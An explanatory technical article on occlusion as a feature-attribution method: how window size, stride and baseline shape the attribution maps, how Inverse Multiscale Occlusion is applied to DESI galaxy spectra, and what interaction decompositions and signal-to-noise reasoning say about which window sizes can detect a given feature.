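# Multiscale Occlusion: Explaining Model Outputs With Windows of Many Sizes

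## Occlusion and the choice of window size

Occlusion is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. The user hides part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If an image classifier becomes much less confident that a picture shows a dog once the dog's face is covered, the face mattered to that classification. Repeating the measurement all over the input gives a map of how much each part mattered. The user chooses the size of the hidden part, and different sizes can give quite different maps for the same output.

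The method is a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a model f that takes an input x of d numbers and returns a single number f(x), such as the score for the class "dog". An attribution method gives each of the d numbers a score, and together the scores divide the credit or blame for f(x). A high score for a patient's blood pressure means that the prediction depends on that reading. It does not show whether blood pressure had anything to do with the illness. A practical advantage of occlusion is that it requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals.

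The procedure starts with the output for the untouched input, f(x). The user then replaces a contiguous block of x with stand-in values, runs the model on the altered input, and records

f(x) − f(x with the block replaced).

A positive difference means that the output fell when the block was removed, so the block had been raising the output, and a negative difference means that the block had been lowering it. The block then moves to a new position and the measurement repeats until the block has covered the whole input.

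The window size, W, is the number of adjacent positions that the user replaces at once or, for images, the side length of the square patch. The stride is the distance the window moves between measurements. The baseline is the reference input that supplies the replacement values, which represent the absence of a feature. Common baselines include zeros, the average of the data, and a blurred copy of the image.

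### A worked example

Take a signal of ten positions: 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. It has a narrow spike at position 2 and a low plateau from position 6 to position 9. Let the model be

f(x) = x₂ + 4 × max(x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉),

which adds the height of the spike to four times the highest value on the plateau. For this signal f(x) = 3 + 4 = 7. The baseline is zero everywhere and the stride is 1.

With W = 1 there are ten measurements. Zeroing position 2 lowers the output from 7 to 4, a score of 3. Zeroing position 6 doesn't change the output, because positions 7, 8 and 9 still hold a 1 and so the maximum is the same. Zeroing any other single plateau position also has no effect, so four of the output's seven points do not appear on the map.

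With W = 4, the window fits in seven places. The windows starting at positions 1 and 2 cover the spike and score 3 each. The window starting at position 6 covers the whole plateau, so the output drops from 7 to 3 and the score is 4. The other windows score 0 because they miss the spike and leave at least one plateau position uncovered. Most positions now lie under several windows, and a common way to give each position a single score is to average the scores of all the windows that cover it.

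| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score, W = 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, W = 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |

The wider window detects the plateau but spreads the spike's score over nearby positions. Position 1 scores as high as the spike, although its value already equals the baseline and the model ignores it. Although the model treats positions 6 and 9 alike, position 9 scores twice as much because fewer windows cover positions near the edge. Still, both maps correctly show how the model's output changes when a stretch of exactly the chosen width is occluded.

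The stride and the baseline also affect the map. If W stays at 4 and the stride rises from 1 to 4, the windows cover positions 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10, the last cut short by the end of the signal. None of them contains the whole plateau, so it disappears from the map again. If the baseline is 1 instead of 0, hiding the plateau replaces ones with ones, so the plateau won't show up at any window size.

Occlusion has another problem, whatever the choice of W. Replacing a block may create an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may be unreliable. Sarpong and Commey give the example of two features that always take the same value in the data. Replacing only one of them gives the model a combination that never occurs there. If the output then drops, the replaced feature may have been important, or the output may be unreliable because the input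 is unfamiliar. The difference f(x) − f(x with the block replaced) is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### From the grey square to current software

Occlusion came out of work on image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether such a network locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square over test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" when the ball was still in view. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer was the text on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. These results suited the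 coarse question about objects and backgrounds. The passage on the experiment doesn't give the size of the square or a reason for choosing it.

Later work varied what filled the occluding patch more readily than the patch's size. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the original procedure, which moves a grey square across the image in fixed steps, and a 2014 extension by Zhou and colleagues, which fills the patch with random pixel values instead of uniform grey.

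Occlusion with a window of one position (W = 1) is called feature ablation. It changes one value, records the difference, and moves on to the next. *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers* (Shen and Melchior, 2023), which studies galaxy spectra (records of a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength), gives two reasons why ablation can miss important features. First, input values are often correlated, and in the paper's data a handful of variables accounts for most of the variation. Second, many interesting features, such as the broad emission lines of quasars, are wider than one pixel. The plateau in the worked example is an extreme version of the problem, since any one of its positions can stand in for the rest.

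Ablation can also fail by producing noisy maps. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) explained a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive-care patients. A week of one patient's data held 231 measurements at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 values. Ablating such values one at a time gave maps that they described as resembling Gaussian noise. They illustrated this on very few patients, too few to estimate how often ablation fails this way.

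Widely used software lets the user choose the window size and applies one size per run. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, requires the user to supply a window shape, but its stride defaults to 1 and its baseline to zero. It averages the scores of overlapping windows, as in the table above. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*, a function for MATLAB, defaults to a mask of 20% of the input size, a stride of 10% and a baseline equal to the mean of each colour channel. The 2021 code of MONAI, a library for medical imaging, uses a box 15 pixels wide, a stride of 1 and a baseline equal to the mean of the image.

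These defaults differ widely. On an image 224 pixels wide, the MathWorks rule gives a square 45 pixels on a side, which hides nine times the area of the MONAI box. A user who runs each program with its default and gets two different maps may attribute the difference to the model or the image, when much of it could come from the window size. Users can call any of these functions again with another size, but they must then decide what to do with the resulting maps.

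### Choosing before knowing

Occlusion with a single window size requires the user to choose that size before anyone knows how wide the relevant feature is. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, for example, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a classifier to tell people with major depression from healthy controls by their EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. They used recordings from 140 participants, with 19 channels sampled 200 times a second, and cut them into two-second segments of 400 samples. For occlusion, they zeroed a window of 50 samples in one channel at a time and moved it by 25 samples, so that neighbouring windows overlapped by half.

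They chose a window of 50 samples as a compromise, because a much larger window might obscure localised patterns and a much smaller one might fail to disturb features spread out over time. That reasoning is fair, but it would justify 30 or 100 samples about as well, and they reported no run with another size. Fifty samples last a quarter of a second, which covers two and a half cycles of an alpha wave at 10 cycles a second but only half a cycle of a slow delta wave at 2 cycles a second. Both bands appear in the study's results from other attribution methods. The classifier, by contrast, runs filters of several lengths side by side to pick up patterns of different duration.

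It is hard to tell how much this affected the published findings, but perhaps not very much. Šarčević and Frid found that time-resolved maps were unstable for their methods, so they averaged over time and ranked whole channels. On their measure of how well channel rankings agree, occlusion scored 0.428, the best of five methods (the others scored between 0.303 and 0.355). A quarter-second window may work well for finding which electrode matters, but window size would make much more difference when asking what kind of event in the signal matters.

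Other medical studies also lack a way to choose the window size. Yadav and Subbian object that occlusion requires a window shape, although nobody has established how long the relevant changes before circulatory failure last. Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, tried windows of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 samples on recorded heartbeats of 187 samples each. All three of their models lost more accuracy as the window widened. This is expected because wider windows remove more of the heartbeat, up to two thirds of it, so the size of the effect alone cannot show which window is right. Resta and colleagues did not offer a method for choosing the best size from the data and left that to future work.

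There are still good reasons to fix the window size. One is that it takes less compute. Occlusion runs the model once for every mask position, and ideally there are as many positions as pixels (Fleuret, *Visualizing the processing in the input*). For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a single map then takes 50,176 runs, and each additional window size takes nearly as many again at the same stride. Wider windows can use a larger stride, which reduces the number of runs, but the worked example lost its plateau at stride 4.

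A single map is also easier to use, because a doctor can view one heatmap beside one heartbeat, while five heatmaps that disagree would themselves need explaining. Fixing the window size in advance also helps because an analyst who tries many sizes may end up showing the one whose map looks most sensible. Sarpong and Commey hold that scores for units of different sizes are not directly comparable unless researchers state how they grouped the inputs. Using one declared window size easily meets that condition and lets readers compare patients.

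The best argument for using a single window size is that people often know the width of the feature they are asking about. The main spike of a normal heartbeat lasts about a tenth of a second, or roughly a dozen samples in the heartbeat recordings above, which have 125 samples a second. (The narrowest window in that experiment was twice as wide.) Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on that spike can set the window to the spike's width and needs no other. Similarly, a user who asks whether a classifier depends on a dog's face can measure the face.

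When the task is to discover what is odd about an input, the user doesn't know beforehand which window size to choose. A galaxy spectrum may be unusual because light from a second source has altered all of it, or because gas flowing out of the galaxy has skewed a single emission line. Shen and Melchior wanted to detect either one without specifying beforehand which to look for. Their method, Inverse Multiscale Occlusion, computes a map for every window size on a list, and the user decides afterwards which sizes matter.

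## How Inverse Multiscale Occlusion works

Inverse Multiscale Occlusion (IMO) inserts pieces of an unusual input into typical inputs and measures how much less probable the typical inputs become. Shen and Melchior designed it to explain the log-probability that a model assigns to a galaxy spectrum.

### The model being explained

The spectra come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which records light from millions of galaxies, quasars and stars. Each spectrum is a list of 7,781 brightness values. The values are spaced 0.8 ångströms (Å, a unit of wavelength) apart, from 3,600 to 9,824 Å, according to *AstroSpecLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for spectra.

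An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the input into a few numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. *Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra I* (Melchior, Liang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPENDER, the autoencoder that IMO relies on. *Beyond traditional emission-line diagnostics* (Alcolea, Siudek and colleagues, 2026) adapted SPENDER to find galaxies with actively feeding black holes. The version that Shen and Melchior explain turns each spectrum into six numbers.

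SPENDER handles redshift separately from the latent code. The expansion of the universe stretches a distant galaxy's light by a factor of 1 + z, where z is the redshift. The decoder first produces the spectrum without this stretch, and a fixed formula then stretches it by the galaxy's known redshift. A user can therefore decode the same latent code at any redshift, which IMO requires.

A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible transformations that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, here a six-dimensional bell curve. Liang, Melchior and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra II*, used one to find the probability of each latent code. If the flow T moves a code s to the point T(s), the code's probability density is

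p(s) = π(T(s)) × |det(∂T/∂s)|,

where π is the density of the bell curve. The determinant measures how much T stretches the space around s. If T spreads the codes in some region over three times the volume, those codes were packed three times as densely before the move, and the formula multiplies by 3 to account for it. Codes in crowded regions get a high p and isolated codes get a low one.

Liang, Melchior and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Detection in the DESI Bright Galaxy Survey*, applied this combination to about 250,000 galaxy spectra. They ranked the spectra by −log p and inspected the top 200 by eye. Below, f(x) is the log-probability of a spectrum x. The model computes it by encoding x and passing the code through the flow.

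Since f depends only on the latent code, IMO can't detect an oddity that the encoder discards, whatever the window size. Nathan (2024), in *Finding Pegasus*, distinguishes spectra with an unusual code from spectra that the decoder rebuilds badly. In a test on DESI spectra, Nathan used an autoencoder to flag the oddest 1% by each criterion, and the two sets had a similarity score of 2.2%. IMO explains why a spectrum has an unusual code, but a spectrum that is odd only because the decoder rebuilds it badly needs another method.

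The values of f are also least reliable for outliers. Liang and colleagues warn in their paper on redshift invariance that very low probabilities identify rare objects, but the exact values may mean little because few training spectra lie nearby.

### The algorithm

The user supplies the unusual spectrum x, its redshift, a dataset of spectra, a number of baselines M and a list of window sizes. The algorithm then has five steps:

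1. Draw a spectrum at random from the dataset, encode it, and decode it at the redshift of x. The result is one baseline, x_b. Repeat until there are M baselines.
2. Run each baseline through the encoder and the flow to get f(x_b).
3. Copy a baseline and overwrite one window of it with the values that x has at the same positions.
4. Run the spliced spectrum through the model and subtract its log-probability from the baseline's.
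5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every position, baseline and window size, then average the scores over the baselines.

For window size W, position i and baseline b, the score is

IMO(W, i, b) = f(x_b) − f(x_b with segment W_i of x).

A positive score means the inserted segment made the baseline less probable, so the segment is unusual. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means the probability density fell by a factor of about 20. A negative score means the baseline became more probable. Ordinary occlusion of the same model would give the opposite sign, because hiding an unusual segment of x should raise the log-probability of x, which makes f(x) − f(x with the block replaced) negative.

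The output is the scale stack, one map for each window size. Shen and Melchior used sizes of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 values, an idea they took from wavelet filtering, which analyses a signal at a series of widths. The user still has to choose this list, but the choice matters much less than choosing one size. Each size is four times the one before, so any feature between 1 and 1,024 values wide is within a factor of two of a size on the list. (Shen and Melchior also give a formula that merges the maps, though their pseudocode returns the stack unmerged.)

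A broad list suits outliers because they have little in common. In *Outlier Detection in Spectroscopy & Photometry*, the slides for a talk, Melchior argues against treating them as a class, since a spectrum can be weird in many ways.

### Choosing and matching the baselines

Decoding every baseline at the redshift of x keeps the spectral features aligned. Hydrogen's Hα line has an unstretched wavelength of 6,563 Å, but it appears at 7,219 Å in a galaxy at redshift 0.1 and at 8,532 Å in one at redshift 0.3, more than 1,600 positions further along the spectrum. If the redshifts didn't match, a window around the line in one galaxy would overwrite a stretch of the other that has no such line, and the result would look odd even if both galaxies were ordinary.

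This step works only if changing a galaxy's redshift leaves its latent code nearly unchanged. Liang and colleagues tested this by altering the redshifts of spectra from an earlier survey. With basic training, the altered and original versions had codes only 1.5 times closer together than those of random pairs of galaxies. Adding two terms to the training objective raised this ratio to 25. Liang and colleagues report a ratio of 21 for the DESI model that IMO explains.

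When the baseline galaxy is much nearer than the outlier, matching makes the decoder predict part of the baseline spectrum. Suppose a galaxy at redshift 0.05 serves as a baseline for an outlier at redshift 0.3. DESI recorded the nearby galaxy's unstretched spectrum only down to 3,429 Å, but the outlier's begins at 2,769 Å. The decoder fills this gap, about a seventh of the baseline, with what it has learned from similar galaxies at other redshifts.

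The redshift can also be wrong. Among the 200 strongest DESI outliers, Liang and colleagues found 35 stars that the survey's software had classified as galaxies, some at cosmological distances. For such a star, IMO would use galaxies at its incorrect redshift as baselines. The map would show where the star differs from those galaxies, but it could not show that the redshift was wrong, because IMO scores only the brightness values.

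Averaging over many baselines keeps one galaxy's peculiarities from determining the map. A randomly drawn baseline may itself be an outlier, for example, and inserting part of x could then make that baseline more probable. Averaging doesn't correct every mismatch, however. A strong Hα line is normal in a galaxy that is forming stars but unusual in one that has stopped. If most baselines have stopped forming stars, an ordinary line may get a positive average score. A positive score therefore means that a segment is unusual when combined with the baseline's other features.

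### Why the method inserts segments instead of removing them

Inverse Multiscale Occlusion starts from a typical baseline, which keeps most of the modified spectrum typical, so the model is more likely to give it a reasonable score. Ordinary occlusion would start from the outlier and replace part of it. Shen and Melchior expect this to give erratic results, because the outlier is already unlike the training data and the altered version almost certainly is too.

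Inverse occlusion measures what a block adds when it is inserted into a baseline that has none of the input's other features. As Sarpong and Commey point out, ordinary occlusion, which removes the block, measures only what it adds to the complete input and ignores every other combination of features.

For the ten-position signal in the first section, the model was x₂ + 4 × max(x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉), and ordinary occlusion with W = 1 missed the plateau. With inverse occlusion, inserting position 6 alone into a baseline of zeros raises the maximum from 0 to 1 and the output by 4. Inserting position 7, 8 or 9 alone has the same effect, so the smallest window is enough to find the whole plateau.

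The results swap when a minimum replaces the maximum. Removing any plateau position from the signal lowers the minimum to 0, so ordinary occlusion finds all four positions with W = 1. Inserting one position into zeros leaves the minimum at 0, so inverse occlusion finds nothing until the window covers the whole plateau.

Inverse occlusion is good at finding features that are each unusual enough on their own. If a spectrum has two, removing one may barely change the log-probability because the other remains, but inserting either into a normal spectrum should lower it. A pattern that is unusual only as a whole needs a window wide enough to contain all of it, so IMO still needs large windows.

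The protection that inversion gives weakens as the window grows. With W = 1, all but one of the values come from the baseline. With W = 1,024, about 13% of the spliced spectrum comes from the outlier. Let N be the length of the input. At W = N the window overwrites the whole baseline, the modified spectrum is the outlier itself, and the score becomes

f(x_b) − f(x).

With W = N, inverse occlusion gives the whole gap in log-probability between a typical spectrum and the unusual one. This doesn't show which part of the spectrum causes the gap, and it depends on the model's output for the unusual spectrum, the kind of input that inversion was meant to avoid. Ordinary occlusion with W = N replaces all of x with the baseline and gives the same gap with the opposite sign. At smaller sizes the two methods have opposite weaknesses, because widening the window makes the modified spectrum more typical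 in ordinary occlusion and less typical in inverse occlusion.

Work on other data supports the idea that the damage grows with the amount replaced. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies medical images, text and tables, and reports that the distortion from removing features correlates strongly with the fraction removed. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant regions changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Black patches are much cruder replacements than segments of real spectrum, so the paper's figures do not carry over to IMO, but the direction of the effect probably does.

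Even a small window can produce an unfamiliar spectrum if the inserted segment is unusual enough. High IMO scores therefore tend to come from inputs on which the model is less reliable. They are good evidence that a segment is unusual but weaker evidence of how unusual it is, so a segment that scores 12 isn't necessarily twice as unusual as one that scores 6.

### Artificial edges

Splicing joins the spectra of two galaxies, whose brightness rarely matches at the ends of the window, so the spliced spectrum usually has a step at each end that neither original had. Preprocessing limits these steps between 5,300 and 5,850 Å by scaling each spectrum so that its median brightness in that range, before stretching, is 1. Farther from this range, the two spectra can differ more in brightness. For example, a galaxy full of young stars is relatively bright at the blue end.

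The model may respond to these steps as if they were real. The encoder in SPENDER's original design first scans the spectrum with filters 5, 11 and 21 values wide, which can detect sharp changes. Real galaxy spectra also have steps, including a break near 4,000 Å. Melchior and colleagues found that SPENDER reconstructs spectra well despite glitches such as badly subtracted light from the night sky. This robustness may reduce the effect of a splice, but the training data contained many of those glitches and no splices.

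The inserted segment is also noisier than its surroundings, because it comes from the raw spectrum while the baseline is a reconstruction. In tests on the earlier survey, SPENDER's reconstructions had about half the noise of the data.

A window in the middle of the spectrum has two edges, whatever its size. At W = 1 the edges are side by side, so a difference in overall brightness becomes a one-value spike. At W = N there are no edges. Averaging over baselines may not remove the effect of these edges, because a step up and a step down can both make a spectrum less probable.

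Running IMO on ordinary spectra at the same redshift would be a simple control. It would measure how much splicing alone lowers the log-probability, and the user could compare the outlier's map with that level. Shen and Melchior report no such control. Without one, sharp peaks well above the rest of a map are fairly safe to interpret, but low positive scores over a wide area could partly come from the splicing.

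### Two descriptions of the window

Shen and Melchior describe the window differently in their text and pseudocode. In the text, the window is centred on position i and moves across the entire input. Each position gets the score of its own window, with no division by length. The pseudocode splits the spectrum into adjacent, non-overlapping blocks of length W, divides each block's score by its length, and gives the result to every position in the block.

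The two versions agree only at W = 1. Shen and Melchior released their code, but the paper does not say which version produced the published maps.

With adjacent blocks, the map changes only at block boundaries, and the position of those boundaries is arbitrary. A feature 16 values wide fits inside a single block of 16 in only one of its 16 possible alignments. In the other 15, a boundary splits it. The first block always starts at the first recorded wavelength, but features move with redshift, so the same feature could fall inside one block in one galaxy and across two blocks in another.

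A window at every position avoids this, because at some position it covers the whole feature, but the map still blurs narrow features. A window of 4, 16 or 64 values has no middle position, and the text doesn't specify which side gets the extra value, so the programmer must decide. The text also doesn't specify what to do near the ends of the spectrum, where a centred window runs past the data.

Averaging over all the windows that cover a position, as in the first section, gives another shape. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) score electrical waveforms this way, with a 64-sample window that moves 8 samples at a time.

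The table compares these conventions for a window size of 4 and an oddity one value wide, far from the ends of the spectrum. The oddity lowers the log-probability by 8 whenever a window includes it. In this example, the block starts one position before the oddity, and the centred window extends one position to the left and two to the right.

| Position relative to the oddity | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
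|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent blocks, not divided | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Adjacent blocks, divided by length (pseudocode) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Centred window, not divided (text) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all covering windows, stride 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Only the average peaks at the right position, but its blur is wider. The block and the centred window both produce a flat stretch four positions wide, so their maps don't show which of the four is responsible. The map for W = 1 would show this, which is a practical reason to keep the whole stack of maps.

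Dividing by length matters mostly when comparing window sizes, because it can change which anomaly looks most important across the stack. Within one map, it rescales every score by the same factor, except in the last block, which is usually shorter. For example, with 7,781 values and W = 1,024, the last block has 613 values.

In a broad anomaly, every value might lower the log-probability by 0.01. If these small effects add up, then without division by W the broad anomaly scores 0.01 at W = 1, 0.64 at W = 64 and 10.24 at W = 1,024. The same one-value oddity scores 8 at every window size, so the broad anomaly outscores it only at the largest of these three sizes. With division, the broad anomaly scores 0.01 at every size, while the oddity's score falls from 8 at W = 1 to 0.008 at W = 1,024.

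The undivided score is the total effect of inserting a segment, and the divided score is the effect per value. Either is reasonable to report, but a user who compares a map for W = 4 with a map for W = 256 has to know which score the maps show. The choice also changes any map that merges window sizes.

### Computing cost

Each score requires one pass through the encoder and the flow. The decoder runs only once per baseline, so its compute is negligible. The next table gives the number of passes for one baseline, with N rounded to 7,800.

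| W | Width in Å | Share of the spectrum | Runs, adjacent blocks | Runs, window at every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.01% | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.05% | 1,950 | 7,800 |
| 16 | 12.8 | 0.2% | 488 | 7,800 |
| 64 | 51.2 | 0.8% | 122 | 7,800 |
| 256 | 204.8 | 3.3% | 31 | 7,800 |
| 1,024 | 819.2 | 13% | 8 | 7,800 |
| Total | | | 10,399 | 46,800 |

With adjacent blocks, each window size needs about a quarter as many runs as the size before it. The single-value map therefore takes three quarters of the runs, and adding the five larger sizes increases the number of runs by only a third. Yadav and Subbian also complain that very short windows make occlusion extremely slow. With a window at every position, every size needs the same number of runs, so six sizes take six times as long as one.

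These totals are for one baseline, and with M baselines they are M times larger. Shen and Melchior do not give the value of M they used. With 100 baselines, one spectrum would need about 1.04 million runs with adjacent blocks or 4.68 million with a window at every position. For the top 200 DESI outliers, the totals would be about 208 million and 936 million. Each run is small and the runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once, but a user would still notice the difference in running time.

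A stride between these extremes would remove much of the dependence on block boundaries with a moderate increase in runs. If each window of 4 or more values moved by a quarter of its length, the six sizes would need about 18,200 runs per baseline, less than twice as many as adjacent blocks need. Every feature up to three quarters as wide as the window would then fit inside at least one window.

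## What mathematics says a window can detect

An occlusion score breaks down exactly into simpler effects, and this breakdown explains why small and large windows miss different things. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, which describes occlusion and thirteen other attribution methods in common terms.

### What goes into a block's score

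Deng and colleagues divide a model's output into independent effects and interactions. A position's independent effect is how much it changes the output when every other position holds its baseline value. An interaction is a change that several positions produce only jointly. Their example is a classifier that scores how much a picture resembles a study room:

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

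where each object counts as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The book has an independent effect of 3. The desk, lamp and book also have an interaction worth 2, which vanishes if any of the three is missing. With all three visible, f = 5.

For two positions a and b, the interaction is

J(a, b) = f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither),

where every position not named in the brackets holds its baseline value. For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts the outputs for all subgroups in the same alternating way. Game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend. The output f(x) equals the output for the baseline plus all the independent effects and all the interactions.

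Occluding a block deletes every term that involves a position in it, so the score is

score of a block = all independent effects inside it + all interactions with at least one position inside it.

Deng and colleagues prove this with a Taylor expansion, which requires a smooth function. But the identity only subtracts the terms that remain after occlusion from the full list of terms, so it also holds for functions with corners, such as a maximum.

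They also checked the formula on a small network trained on handwritten digits, keeping only the effects of single pixels and pairs. For patches of 2 by 2 pixels, the result differed from the actual occlusion scores by 2.36% on average. The baseline was a randomly perturbed copy of the input. With a baseline further from the input, larger groups of pixels could account for more of the score.

Because of the interactions, block scores do not add up from pixel scores. In the study room, hiding the book costs 5 points, and hiding the desk or the lamp costs 2 points each. These scores sum to 9, although the output is only 5, because the interaction appears in all three. Hiding the desk and lamp together costs 2 points, not 4. For any two blocks A and B that don't overlap,

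score(A and B together) = score(A) + score(B) − interactions that touch both.

A user therefore can't compute the W = 64 map by adding up the W = 1 scores, unless the model has no interactions within those 64 positions. The wider map requires separate runs of the model, and it contains information that the narrow map lacks.

Deng and colleagues consider this behaviour a flaw in occlusion. They hold that only the positions involved in an interaction should get credit for it, and that their credit should add up to the size of the interaction. Occlusion with patches meets neither requirement. If a patch contains the lamp and a piece of bare wall, for instance, the wall's pixels also score 2. This is a problem only if one reads the patch's score as a score for each of its pixels. The double counting is harder to avoid, since a desk and a lamp in separate patches each get the full 2 points for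 the same interaction. Shapley values, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes as occlusion with a much broader set of patterns, divide each interaction equally among its members. The book then scores 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each, which adds up to 5.

Inverse occlusion includes fewer interactions, because inserting a block into a baseline adds only the terms whose positions all lie inside the block. Placing a desk and a lamp in an empty room adds nothing to the study-room score, since the interaction appears only when the book is there too. This is why IMO needs large windows for patterns that are unusual only as a whole.

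What counts as an interaction depends on the point around which the model is expanded. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) used the input instead of the baseline in an earlier version of the analysis, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. Their formula for the same patch score contains only interactions between positions inside the patch. The two results are compatible because the later paper describes the effects of adding features to the baseline, while the earlier one describes the effects of changing features of the input. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices.

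### Redundant evidence and cancelling evidence

Two functions of two inputs show how a window can be too small or too large. In both, a = b = 1 and the baseline is 0. The last three columns give the change in output when the user inserts values into the baseline.

| Function | Hide a | Hide b | Hide both | Insert a | Insert b | Insert both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
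| a − b | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The function max(a, b) is a two-position version of the plateau in the first section. The inputs interact, which is why ordinary occlusion missed that plateau at W = 1 and inverse occlusion found it. Each input has an independent effect of 1, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Hiding a alone removes its effect and the interaction, so the output changes by 1 − 1 = 0. Hiding both inputs lowers the output by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Inserting a alone adds only its independent effect, so the output rises by 1.

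Gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, also miss redundant evidence. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

A wider window helps only when the redundant pieces are close together. If two copies of a feature lie 500 positions apart, a contiguous window has to cover both and everything between them, so its score won't show which parts mattered.

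*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the full output. A good method should highlight both. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to highlight only one. Other methods highlighted both, but some of these, such as Guided Backpropagation, also highlighted features that had no effect on the output. A wide occlusion window has a similar weakness, because it detects redundant features partly by giving the same score to everything it covers.

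With a − b, single-position windows detect both inputs, but a window covering both does not. Hiding a lowers the output by 1 and hiding b raises it by 1, so the wider window scores 0. The two inputs have no interaction, and inverse occlusion also gives 0. This score is correct, because removing both inputs leaves the output unchanged. But a user who sees only the wider window's map might conclude that this part of the input has no effect on the output, when each half has a strong effect.

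A wide window can hide evidence that cancels out whenever a model compares neighbouring values, for example to detect an edge or a lopsided line. Deng and colleagues (2021) discuss the same problem and describe attribution methods that keep positive and negative contributions separate. Occlusion does not separate them, so the only safeguard is to use a smaller window as well.

### A window as wide as the feature

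Noise is another reason to match the window to the feature, even in a model without interactions. The following derivation illustrates the trade-off with a very simple additive model. It is not a theorem about neural networks.

Suppose a block's score is the sum of one contribution from each position it covers. A feature of width w adds d at each of its positions. Every position also adds random noise with a standard deviation of s, independent of the noise elsewhere. A well-aligned window of width W covers min(w, W) positions of the feature, so the feature contributes d × min(w, W) to the score. The variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the score has a variance of W × s² and a standard deviation of s × √W. The signal-to-noise ratio is

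SNR = d × min(w, W) / (s × √W).

While the window is narrower than the feature, widening it raises the signal in proportion to W but the noise only in proportion to √W, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises. Once the window is wider than the feature, widening it further adds only noise. The ratio peaks at W = w, where it equals (d/s) × √w.

| W | Wide, weak feature (w = 64, d/s = 0.5) | Narrow, strong feature (w = 4, d/s = 2) |
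|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.25 |

No single window size works well for both features. W = 16 is the best compromise, but it gives each feature only half its best ratio. At W = 64, the wide feature stands out clearly, but the narrow one is no larger than the noise.

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the noise in this model represents measurement noise in the input and differences between randomly chosen baselines. Averaging over more baselines reduces the effect of those differences but not the measurement noise, because inverse occlusion inserts the same noisy segment into every baseline.

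Dividing scores by the window's length does not change the ratio, since it scales signal and noise equally. However, neither version of IMO that Shen and Melchior describe gives a score that peaks at the feature's width, where the undivided score stops rising and the divided score starts to fall. In this model, dividing by √W would produce a peak there.

Radio astronomers use the same formula to search for fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio waves from beyond the Milky Way. Adámek and Armour (2019), in *Single Pulse Detection Algorithms for Real-time Fast Radio Burst Searches using GPUs*, slide a flat window along the recording, add up the values inside it and divide the sum by the noise expected for a window of that width. For a rectangular pulse, they derive the same peak, which occurs when the window is as wide as the pulse.

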